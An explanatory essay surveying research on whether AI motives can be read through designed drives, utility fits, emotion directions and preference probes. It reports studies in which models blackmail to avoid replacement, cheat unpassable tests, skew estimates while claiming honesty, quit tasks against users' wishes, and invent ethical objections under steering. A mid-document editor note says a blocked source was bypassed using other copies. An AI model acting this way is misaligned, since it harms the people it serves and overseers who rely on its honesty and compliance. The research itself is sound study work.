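Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two interacting systems. A learning subsystem learns from experience during the animal's life. A steering subsystem, mostly hard-wired, sets the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape this learning. Byrnes thinks engineers may someday build AI along these lines.

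The steering subsystem can detect sugar on the tongue but has no concept of a bakery. The learning subsystem has that concept, but stores it among many others without labels, so the steering subsystem can't identify it. Byrnes's "thought assessors" connect the two. Each assessor takes the current thought as input and predicts one signal that the steering subsystem can use, such as a sweet taste. If the taste arrives when the assessor did not predict it, the assessor adjusts to associate the taste with the thoughts active at the time.

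Suppose a hungry person thinks of walking to the bakery. The assessor for eating gives a high forecast, so the person's mouth waters and the steering part approves the plan. Anyone who can read the forecast can also see that the plan is expected to lead to eating. Neither the observer nor the steering part needs to understand bakeries.

Byrnes describes the overall valuation of a thought as roughly a weighted sum:

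value = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …

Each a is how strongly a concept features in the thought, and each c is the learned value of that concept. In one of Byrnes's examples, a tired person considers picking a cabinet lock to get candy. Suppose eating candy has a value of +2 and standing up has a value of −1 (the numbers are invented). If the person is confident of opening the lock, the candy features at 0.9, and the plan's value is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If the lock looks difficult, the candy features at 0.3, the plan's value is −0.4, and the person stays on the sofa. The world model estimates whether the plan would work, so the valuation only has to encode that candy is good.

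An AI system built this way could have several drives, such as curiosity and a wish to follow norms, and a separate assessor that forecasts how well a plan would serve each of them. A hand-written formula would then combine the forecasts. Suppose a plan scores 0.8 for curiosity and 0.2 for norm-following, each with a weight of 0.5. Its value is 0.5, and curiosity supplies 0.4 of that. An engineer could learn this without understanding the plan, even if the plan served curiosity only through a long chain of indirect benefits. For instance, a certain way of brainstorming might have helped with proving theorems, which had helped with debugging code, and so on.

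With separate drives, an engineer can see which drive supports a plan as well as the total score, while LeCun's single critic gives only the total. The engineer could also change what the system pursues immediately by adjusting the drives' weights, much as nausea makes even the idea of cake unappealing. Byrnes points out that a system with strong preferences about the future would have a reason to take control of those weights.

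Byrnes calls what the assessors provide "ersatz interpretability", an inferior imitation of the ability to look anywhere in a network and understand it, and does not claim that they make motives fully readable. The assessors cover only a fixed list of questions, so an engineer who installed one for eating and none for deceiving people would learn nothing about deception.

The answers can also be wrong, because the assessors learn mainly from what the system has experienced. Byrnes has read about the effects of cocaine but never tried it, and reports that the thought of taking it is mostly neutral. Similarly, an assessor might forecast no harm from an unfamiliar plan because nothing like it had ever set off the harm signal, even if the system's world model predicted the harm. The system can also credit the wrong cause, as when somebody wins a prize and comes to value the underwear they were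 wearing. For very powerful systems, Byrnes considers the reliability of these forecasts essentially the same problem as inner alignment, the unsolved problem of getting a system's learned valuations to match the reward that trained them.

An AI system might also manipulate its own assessors. People cannot cry at will, but they can bring on tears by imagining something sad, and the system might similarly learn which thoughts shift its assessors. It might even be able to edit the assessors directly.

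In 2026 Byrnes revised the series of posts that sets out this model and added a warning about relying on interpretability. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists four difficulties with reading the system's main store of knowledge. Some of what the system has learned may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if careful study can explain one entry, engineers would have millions to get through. The system also keeps learning, so they would have to keep pausing it to analyse it again, and a company that paused would lose out to one that did not. Byrnes considers it irrelevant whether such a system would be easier to read than a language model, since all four difficulties would remain.

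The assessors avoid the first two difficulties because each assessor has a single meaning that its designers chose in advance. They partly avoid the third because an assessor keeps producing forecasts while the system learns, though engineers would still have to check that those forecasts remained accurate.

### A drive that develops in a virtual Petri dish

LeCun's and Byrnes's designs both begin with a hand-written standard of good and bad. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) tries to do without one. The paper borrows Freud's terms only to describe a division of labour. The "id" determines whether the system should continue, stop or change what it is doing, and the "ego", a reasoning system such as a language model, works out how to do it. Today's AI agents get much of this control from a harness, the surrounding software that supplies objectives, retries and stopping rules. Shkolnikov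 wants a learned drive to take over part of that job.

The experiment tests one of the proposal's premises, that a useful drive can develop without a task-specific objective in something too simple to reason. A simulated "bacteria bot" moves around a dish containing two sources, one of which is food. It can sense a short-range signal from each source and a longer-range signal from a rough estimate of the food's location. A weak built-in command pushes the body toward the estimated location, and a small controller adds its own push. In the worlds where sensing matters, this controller is a linear formula with twenty parameters.

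No reward tells the controller to approach the food. Instead, each controller occupies the body for a limited time, measured by a clock that runs twenty times more slowly near food. When the time is up, a slightly mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the same body, which keeps its position and speed. A controller that spends a fraction f of its time near food therefore lasts

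lifetime = L / (1 − 0.95f)

where L is its lifetime without any food. At f = 0.5 it lasts about 1.9 times as long as one that never finds food, and at f = 0.9 about 6.9 times. Controllers that last longer have more chances to leave copies.

Shkolnikov concedes that the slower clock provides a fitness criterion for the population, and one could object that this makes it a reward for finding food under another name. Shkolnikov claims only that no controller ever receives a score or observes how long it has left. An inspector would therefore find no stored goal labelled "food" in the controller, only weights that survived because the controllers that had them stayed near food.

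Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel for 100 controller lifetimes in each condition, and repeated each condition with three random seeds. The main measure is occupancy, the share of time the population spends in the food region during the last twenty lifetimes.

In World 1, the estimate of the food's location was good enough for the built-in command to bring the body close. Shkolnikov expected selection to produce steering by the sensors, but the controllers settled on a nearly constant backward push. This kept the body too slow for its heading to update, so it faced in one fixed direction and came to rest just inside the food region. Occupancy improved as a result, and the improvement could easily have been credited to steering.

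In a control run, Shkolnikov replaced the learned controller with a constant backward force that reads no sensor, position or clock, and this reproduced the whole improvement. Constant forces in other directions worked less well. A hand-built controller that steered by its sensors performed better still, so selection had produced an easy trick and missed a better strategy.

Shkolnikov then designed World 2 to defeat the trick. The food moved while the estimate of its location stayed out of date, and the best blind push reached an occupancy of only 0.405. The evolving populations started at 0.034 and reached 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856 in the three seeds, all above the hand-built controller's 0.674. Control populations whose lifetimes did not depend on food stayed below the blind push. Performance dropped sharply when Shkolnikov removed the signal for the food's direction, which is good evidence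 that the controllers used it. World 2 failed two of five checks on whether the starting population could easily improve through evolution, but Shkolnikov reported the runs anyway.

To test whether the drive could change, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food signal halfway through World 3, so that a controller that had steered toward food now steered away from it. Occupancy fell below 0.01 in frozen populations. In populations whose mutation rate could itself evolve, it recovered to above 0.405 in all three seeds, as the typical weight on the food signal changed sign. Recovery was less dependable with mutation steps of a fixed size. Occupancy stayed near zero in every run with one step size, and reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048 with the other.

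In a separate test, Shkolnikov moved the food to the other source. The adapting populations reached 0.802, 0.540 and 0.715, compared with 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198 for frozen ones.

These results show convincingly that selection can produce a useful drive in a tiny controller and then revise it. They are little guide to how often that would happen, because the lineages within a run share a world and a stream of random numbers, so Shkolnikov counts only three independent observations per condition. The experiment did not include a language model, and nobody has tested the combined system of id and ego or its proposed safeguards. Shkolnikov lists nine risks for such systems. The experiment demonstrates two of them, the selection of unintended strategies and a change of behaviour during operation. It implies one more and leaves six untested.

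### What a curiosity bonus leaves behind

In the Petri dish, nobody knew in advance what drive would develop. Inspection is easier to test when designers add a motivational signal themselves and then examine what trace it leaves in the trained network. Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri (2025), in *Toward Explainable Offline RL*, did this with decision transformers, networks that learn to choose actions from recordings of earlier behaviour. Their agents controlled four simulated bodies (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d).

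The added signal comes from a standard method for producing curiosity. A frozen network with random weights turns each input x into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict the list. Designers normally use the prediction error as a surprise bonus that encourages exploration. An agent that learns from recordings cannot explore, so Guiducci and colleagues added the error to the quantity that training minimizes:

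total loss = ordinary loss + |prediction(x) − target(x)|²

A curious agent seeks out large errors, but this training pushes the network to make them small. Even though the designers know exactly what they added, its usual name is misleading about what it does.

One version applied the signal to the state embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the network first converts each situation. The other applied it to the output of the transformer, later in the processing. Guiducci and colleagues then measured the state embeddings of both versions and of a network without the signal. One measure was their spread, which is the total variance of the numbers. Another was the average similarity between pairs of embeddings, where a value near 0 means that they point in unrelated directions. These are the results from the cleaner set of recordings:

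| Body | Spread, no signal | Spread, signal on embeddings | Similarity, no signal | Similarity, signal on transformer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 620.8 | 526.0 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| HalfCheetah | 628.0 | 632.0 | 0.027 | 0.044 |
| Hopper | 584.6 | 509.0 | 0.080 | 0.117 |
| Walker2d | 608.4 | 523.3 | 0.081 | 0.073 |

Guiducci and colleagues conclude that the first version makes embeddings more compact and the second makes them less alike. The first pattern holds for three of the four bodies here, and for all four on a noisier set of recordings. Shrinking the embeddings is probably an easy way to shrink the prediction error, which would explain this pattern. The second pattern is much weaker. Similarity fell for Ant and Walker2d but rose by 63% for HalfCheetah and 47% for Hopper.

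Many of the differences between the trained networks are statistically significant, but the tests appear to compare repeated runs of the best network of each kind. They do not show that training a new network with the same signal would have the same effect. An inspector who found compact embeddings in an unfamiliar network would have some reason to suspect a signal of the first kind, but many other training choices could also make embeddings compact.

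Guiducci and colleagues also try to explain why the signal improves performance, but their evidence is thin. For Walker2d, they report a correlation of −0.950 between similarity and performance, based on three data points, one average for each kind of network. With so few points, two unrelated quantities would produce a correlation that strong about one time in five. They also report only the strongest of three measures for each body, which makes a high correlation more likely. The performance gains are mostly small. In Ant, the best score rose from 88.84 to 90.49, with a standard deviation of about 5 across training runs. A conference abstract of the work, *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers*, still presents the correlations as strong.

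Even a perfectly reliable trace would reveal little about motivation. Spread and similarity describe the overall shape of the embeddings, so at best they could show that someone used a certain training signal, not what the trained agent now tends to seek or avoid.

### From a known place to a readable motive

Shkolnikov argues that an explicit id would make a long-running system easier to inspect. Current harnesses scatter control across prompts, schedules, memories and retry rules, while an id would gather it into one component that engineers could monitor. This would plausibly make the drive easier to find, but it might well make it harder to understand. People write most of those prompts and retry rules, and other people can read them, but an id would replace that text with numbers.

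A larger id is harder to inspect. Shkolnikov could follow the weight on the food signal as it changed sign because there were only twenty weights. But a general-purpose id would need memory and enough capacity to recognize recurring patterns across many kinds of work. It would probably be a large network, and its activations would be as hard to label as a language model's.

Separation does make experiments easier. Shkolnikov could swap the learned controller for a blind push because the controller was a distinct part whose output was added to another force. Engineers could similarly replace LeCun's critic with a constant and check which choices changed. In a network that mixes motivation with everything else, they would first have to find the part to replace. This may be the best argument for a separate drive, and it holds even if no one understands the drive's contents.

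A further problem is that a correct inspection can go out of date if the drive keeps learning. Byrnes expects that a brain-like system's long-run habits will depend on its reward function and the world it ends up in, and hardly at all on its "childhood" training environment. If so, a laboratory inspection would reveal little about the same system after some years of work. Freezing the drive would keep the inspection valid, but it can also lead to bad behaviour. The frozen populations in World 3, whose weights did not change, steered away from the food.

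As a compromise, Shkolnikov suggests freezing most of the drive, letting only a small part adapt, and keeping permissions and hard limits outside the drive. Engineers could then watch the small part for changes, but they would still have to interpret them. When Shkolnikov reversed the food signal, the weights shifted and the bot went back to the same source. When Shkolnikov moved the food, the weights also shifted, but the bot went to a different source. An alarm on the weights would have gone off both times, and an engineer would have had to watch the bot to find out whether it was pursuing something new.

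## The case that trained models already contain readable valuations

Some researchers look for motivation inside already-trained models instead of building a separate drive. They argue that a model which consistently picks the same kinds of task must compute something that determines those choices. If this is a direction in the model's activations, an engineer can read it, then alter it and see whether the choices change. This requires no new architecture or predefined list of needs, because the values come from the model's own choices.

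### From choices to a utility score

To look for a valuation inside a model, researchers need numbers to compare its activations with. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) got these numbers by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Since a model may favour whichever option comes first, the researchers asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

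They then gave every outcome a utility that varies a little from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the gap between the two means into a probability. Equal means give 50%.

Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1, property rights have a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5 (the numbers are invented). The fraction is 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should pick the parrot 84% of the time. If it also picks property rights over a third outcome 84% of the time, and the variance is the same, the third outcome has a mean of −1. The formula then predicts that the parrot will beat the third outcome about 98% of the time. Researchers can check this prediction against comparisons they left out of the fitting.

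The check matters because software will fit scores to any set of answers, including coin flips. Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores predicted choices better in larger models. They also looked for circles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin flips would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

Probes given only the activations for a single outcome also predicted the mean and variance of its score, and in larger models these predictions accounted for the choices nearly as well as the fitted scores did. Nobody had designed these models to store a valuation, so this is the basic evidence that training alone can produce a readable one.

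Utilities can also reveal values that a model would deny having. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the model's utility for N lives in each country, then used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country the model valued as much as one life in another. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

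Such scores don't show whether a model likes an outcome. Adding 5 to every mean leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so a model that disliked everything on the list would get the same scores as one that liked everything, provided it ranked the outcomes alike. The scores predict which of two outcomes the model will pick when it has to pick one, but not whether it would act to bring about either without being asked. Free answers are somewhat better evidence. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-scoring option more than 60% of the time, though they were still responding to a prompt.

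A model can also say which state of the world it prefers without having to act on that preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models by making them carry out the tasks they chose. The models still showed stable preferences, which were stronger and more coherent in the more capable models. They avoided tedious work and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The training objectives did not explain many of these preferences, including one for "leisure".

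### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Mazeika and colleagues started from choices and looked for a matching pattern in the activations. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) instead begins with human emotion words and works toward choices. The researchers compiled 171 words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories whose characters experience each emotion. They ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and extracted a direction for each word.

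Gilg and colleagues describe the method as a difference in means. Researchers average the activations over stories about one emotion and subtract a comparison average. For example, if activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and stories about desperation averaged (4, 1, 2) while the comparison averaged (2, 1, 2), the "desperate" direction would be (2, 0, 0). This is simpler than fitting a probe and uses no information about what the model prefers, so any link between these directions and the model's choices is not an artifact of the method.

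A direction built from stories might merely respond to emotional vocabulary. To test this, the researchers wrote messages from a user who has taken some Tylenol and wants advice, changing only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" direction became less active. Emotional vocabulary can't explain these changes, since it was the same in every message.

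The researchers then drew up 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between pairs. Directions for pleasant emotions were more active for the activities the model preferred. Adding such a direction while the model read an option made the model more likely to choose it. So emotion directions predict this model's choices between described activities and can shift them.

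The directions also affect misconduct. In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, although the released model rarely does. Adding the "desperate" direction or weakening "nervous" raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. A moderate amount of anger also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage.

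The researchers saw the same pattern in programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. When they weakened "calm", the model wrote outbursts in capital letters as it cheated. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some runs the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, and the text showed no sign of the state the researchers had induced.

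Anthropic found that the directions are mostly local. They follow whichever emotion matters for the text the model is reading or about to write, so they don't give an inspector a mood to look up. While Claude writes a story, they follow the character, and they may return to Claude's own situation when the story ends. In the blackmail test, "desperate" was already active while the model read the executive's pleading emails, before it had considered what Alex should do. A monitor that raised an alarm at that point would have detected the executive's desperation. CompanionAgent's need for nurturing has a value between messages, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no known equivalent, so an inspector would have to take a reading at every step and work out whose emotion it described.

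Later results complicate the link between pleasant emotions and preference. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a published report on the model's tests, Anthropic wrote 3,600 tasks and had several Claude models repeatedly choose one of two tasks and complete it. It used these choices to give each task an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. In all four models it probed, ratings correlated positively with the intensity (arousal) of the emotions represented, at 0.35 to 0.43. Correlations with the pleasantness (valence) of those emotions ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. For Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the three emotions that best predicted a preferred task.

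The choice of options may explain much of the difference. The 64 activities ranged from appealing to repugnant, while most of the 3,600 tasks were based on ordinary use, and many of the preferred ones involved hard problems or people in trouble. Anthropic concludes that preferred tasks are associated with heightened engagement, but not necessarily with positive emotion. An engineer who used the directions for pleasant emotions as a general measure of what these models prefer would have misjudged them.

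### A preference direction in Gemma

Emotion words may be the wrong words for describing what a model favours. Gilg and colleagues avoided them by fitting a probe directly to the model's choices between tasks, using the utility method of Mazeika and colleagues. The 6,000 tasks included real chat requests, competition mathematics and requests for help with harmful schemes, and the model had to complete whichever task it chose. The readout of this probe, described earlier, correlates at about 0.87 with Gemma-3-27B's preferences among new tasks.

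A probe could reach that figure without detecting any preference. For example, Gemma tends to avoid harmful requests, so a probe that only recognised such requests would predict many choices correctly. Gilg and colleagues therefore ran several tests to separate evaluative from descriptive information.

In the first check, they trained the probe on 13 of 14 topics, such as coding and fiction, and tested it on the one left out. The correlation fell only to about 0.83. For a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, it fell from 0.94 to 0.87. A probe that had only memorised which topics the model likes would have had no information about the omitted topic.

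They also trained a probe on a text encoder, a model that turns a passage into numbers representing its content and never chooses between tasks. If content alone explained the scores, this probe should have done as well as the ones trained on the chatbots' activations. But the probes on Gemma and Qwen both beat it, and by a wider margin on hidden topics. The comparison is demanding because they trained the encoder probe on the same utilities, so it could pick up some evaluation too.

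The most telling test kept the tasks fixed and changed the persona, the character that a language model enacts. A chatbot enacts a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can give it another persona. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless one on the same topic and supplied a reply that carried out each request. At the end of each reply they read the probe, which they had trained only on the default Assistant. The table shows the average readout for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

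| Probe | Default Assistant | "Evil" persona |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the Assistant persona, both probes score harmless tasks higher than harmful ones. Under the evil persona, the Gemma probe scores harmful tasks higher, while the encoder probe still favors harmless ones. A probe that detected harmfulness would not reverse, so the Gemma result suggests that the direction represents something closer to how good a task is from the current persona's point of view. A persona prompt alone does not cause the reversal. With a persona called Aura, which claims to have inner experience but has no preference for harm, the gap shrinks but harmless tasks still score higher.

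The clean flip is narrower evidence than the table suggests. It appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the end of a reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at either point, the gap shrank toward zero but did not change sign. The encoder's ratings of true and false statements also swapped when a prompt told the model to lie.

Smaller changes of taste provide broader support because they show up in both models. Gilg and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence biography and varied one sentence, so that the character was either fascinated by talks on AI or found them painfully dull. They compared the readouts for 50 tasks, and the task that matched the altered sentence came first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. In another experiment, they told the model that it loved mathematics and hated cheese, then offered it a mathematics problem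 about cheese. The instructions did not specify which taste took priority, yet the readout followed the model's choices.

The evidence that the valuation affects Gemma's choices comes from steering. Steering two tasks in opposite directions moved the rate at which Gemma chose one of them from about 1% to about 99%, and this worked even when one task was harmful. Steering only one task had a weaker effect. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one down could stop Gemma from choosing it, but pushing it up made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because most harmless tasks already had high valuations.

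The direction was fitted only to choices between tasks, but it also controls some of the behaviour that safety training is supposed to ensure. In one scenario, a finance chief wants help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Adding the direction over the words that revealed the problem suppressed the ethical objection Gemma would otherwise have raised. Subtracting it over the matching words in harmless versions of such requests led Gemma to invent an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when the researchers steered a neutral passage of similar length. When they applied steering to the whole text, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%.

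There is also some evidence that Gemma often chooses a task before it writes a word. Gilg and colleagues gave it the same two tasks in the opposite order, copied the activations from the marker that ends the user's turn, and pasted them into the original run. Gemma's choice reversed in 57% of cases, so an inspector could in principle intervene at that marker. However, the activations partly encoded just the position of a task. Pasting them into a prompt with two unrelated tasks still reversed the choice about 31% of the time, as if they encoded "take the second one".

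A probe can predict a model's choices accurately even when steering has little effect on them. The probe was more accurate on Qwen than on Gemma, but steering shifted Qwen's choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma, on a scale where 1 is complete control. The Qwen trial used only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen may need a different steering method because it sends each token through a few of many specialist subnetworks. So far, the evidence for a direction that both predicts and controls choices comes from one mid-sized model. Even in that model, changing choices by steering along a direction does not prove that they normally depend on it.

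### One direction, several characters

If the readout changes with the persona, an inspector needs to know whether the personas share one valuation or each have their own. Gilg and colleagues compared the Assistant with six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian who rejects whatever most people would choose.

The evil persona is the hardest test of whether a probe trained on one persona works on another, because its preferences correlate with the Assistant's at −0.15. The probe trained on the Assistant still predicted the evil persona's preferences, with a correlation of +0.24, when it read activations that arose under that persona. This prediction is weak and explains only about 6% of the variation, but a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have produced a slightly negative correlation. In all 42 pairings of a training persona with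 a different test persona, the probe predicted preferences better than assuming that the two personas had the same tastes.

Steering transferred to other personas better than reading did. Steering with the Assistant's direction moved their choices from about 5% to about 95% on average. It could also make the evil persona pick a harmless task over a harmful one, which suggests the direction doesn't just make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

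In open conversation, adding the direction amplified whichever character was active. On questions that invited self-reflection, a judge's rating of the evil persona's evilness rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale, at 1.02. A high readout therefore means roughly that a task suits the active character, not that the task is good or even that the developers would want the model to like it. An inspector who does not know which character is active may draw the opposite of the right conclusion.

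Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a preference that persists beneath all the personas. On some views, the same underlying agent plays every persona, and an inspector would want to know that agent's preferences. The researchers looked for a shared bias in the probes' errors, most obviously towards the Assistant's tastes. After they allowed for the tested persona's real tastes, the predictions still correlated at 0.67 with the tastes of the persona that had supplied the training data, compared with 0.29 for the Assistant's. When they allowed for both personas' tastes, what was left resembled the mathematician's tastes slightly more than the Assistant's. These results fit the theory that a model's behaviour comes from its personas, though the test would have missed an underlying agent with no preference between coding and fiction.

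The sharing also has practical limits. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist, so that the character was in the model's weights and not only in a prompt. The Assistant's probe failed on the sadist, with a correlation of −0.10, and the sadist's probe failed on the Assistant, with a correlation of 0.05. Results from a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, were more encouraging, since the original model's probe beat the shared-tastes baseline on all eleven retrained characters. But further training might give a model new motives that an inspector would need to detect, and the Qwen result suggests that an old probe may fail in that case.

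### From choosing a task to doing one

The evidence so far comes mostly from brief decisions. Someone describes the options, the model picks one, and the test ends with the answer or a single completed task. A model that works unattended for a day is rarely given a list of options, and has to decide for itself how hard to try and when to stop.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences models show when choosing from a menu affect how hard they work. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high for some entries and low for others. A panel of language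 models compared the entries without seeing the promises. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the quality of the writing could change.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
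| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote no better when success would fund outcomes they had consistently chosen. They did write worse when it would fund something bad, so they were not ignoring the sponsor's promise. The lack of improvement is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer a model's drives from its utilities. It bears less directly on Gilg's direction, which comes from choices about what to work on rather than rankings of distant events. Zhou and Ackerman measured no activations, so their experiment doesn't show whether a preference readout would have predicted the quality of the writing.

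*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in strategic games. When playing, models appeared less concerned about others and the environment than in dedicated preference tests, and they favoured their own payoff more strongly than those tests predicted. Poor planning may explain part of any such gap, since a player who misjudges the consequences of a move can look selfish without being so.

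Yet values do affect a model's behaviour even when nobody has offered it a choice. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on the answer. In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was at most 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered its figure to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, and kept asserting that it was giving an honest estimate. In an exploratory experiment with agents, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

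These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. A preference between a good cause and a bad one, or between two recipients, can influence a model's work even if a fine-grained ranking of sponsored outcomes does not. Nobody can infer from a utility score alone which preferences will influence the work.

Emotion directions are the only readouts here that researchers have tracked through longer tasks. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the "desperate" direction grew more active as the model repeatedly failed a task, then dropped once the model found a way to cheat the test. This pattern seems to reflect a drive, but the timing would be the same if the direction only represented that the model had run out of options.

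Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues for that second reading. In one episode, the model faced a statement that it could not prove. "Desperate" rose during its genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. As the model presented its final proof, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose, although the proof was wrong. Peiris takes this to mean that the directions track situations, such as being stuck or having a finished answer, and look emotional because people describe those situations in emotional language. A monitor could still use "desperate" to flag stalled work. But if Peiris is right, an observer could infer from "satisfied" only that the model was presenting its work as complete.

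Peiris also points to tests in which pleasant emotion directions made Claude Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions, while unpleasant ones made it stop and reason. Although desperation goes with cheating, these results mean that a monitor could not treat all unpleasant readings as dangerous and all pleasant ones as safe. It would need to interpret each reading separately for each kind of work.

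Some of the behaviour that inspectors would most like to explain has no published readout. Several Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview had given up on a task, said it was too difficult and that it did not want to continue, and kept refusing through several more exchanges. Anthropic's monitors, which assess the emotion expressed in a model's text, did not detect these cases. Reading a preference probe throughout such a session might show whether the task's value to the model had been falling before it quit.

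---

I did not use S8, the emotion-concept paper. According to the researcher's note, the tool blocked it as "not to be used" under any address. The researcher asked you to decide whether this covers the transformer-circuits copy, and I saw no decision. I described the study from Anthropic's summary page and other sources instead, so these items from your brief are missing: the 4,032 pairings, the correlations of 0.71 and −0.74, the Elo effects of +212 and −303, and the steered misconduct rates. This note to the editor should come out before publication.

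## The case that there is no separate layer to inspect

Steering along a single direction can reverse Gemma's choices between tasks, but that does not show that Gemma has motives separate from its knowledge and habits. Sceptics give three reasons why there may be no such separate layer. Computer scientists have proved that many different motives fit the same behaviour. Some psychologists think that even human motives summarise behaviour rather than cause it. Some language model researchers suggest that a model's motives belong to whatever character it is playing.

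### Different rewards, same behaviour

Engineers often use reward shaping, which gives a learning agent extra reward for partial progress. The agent may then collect the extra reward instead of doing the job. One agent, rewarded for progress toward a goal on a bicycle, learned to ride in a loop and keep collecting the reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards avoid this problem.

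In their method, engineers give each situation a number called its potential, Φ. Moving from situation s to situation s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose a robot can be in room A, with a potential of 0, or room B, with a potential of 10, and γ is 0.9.

| Move | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
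| Stay in B | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Stay in A | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |

If the robot goes to B and straight back, it gains 9 and loses 10 one step later, so the discounted total is 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. If it goes to B and stays there forever, it gains 9 and then loses 1 at every step. The discounted losses, 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, add up to 9, so the total is again 0.

This works for any route, because each step adds a discounted potential that the next step subtracts. After n steps, all that remains is

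γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, the first term approaches zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every plan from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best plan in every environment. For example, if the robot earned 9 points for entering B and lost nothing for leaving, it might keep leaving and re-entering B to collect more points.

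An observer who sees only the robot's best behaviour therefore can't tell whether entering B earns it 9 extra points or none. An inspector who read only the "+9 for entering B" part of the reward function would probably conclude, wrongly, that the robot is strongly drawn to room B. The rest of the function shows that the robot has no more reason to go there than before.

The same ambiguity affects what a robot learns. Many agents store a Q-value for each action in each situation, which estimates the total future reward. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of ways to choose actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable. In the two-room example, the second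 learner's Q-values for actions in room B would always be 10 higher than the first's. An inspector who compared the stored numbers would report that the second learner values room B more, even though the difference doesn't affect its behaviour.

This sort of ambiguity is fairly harmless, since all the rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Other ambiguities shrink with more evidence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), which characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies, cites earlier findings that combining behaviour from several tasks narrows down the possible rewards.

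### A rational robot and its opposite

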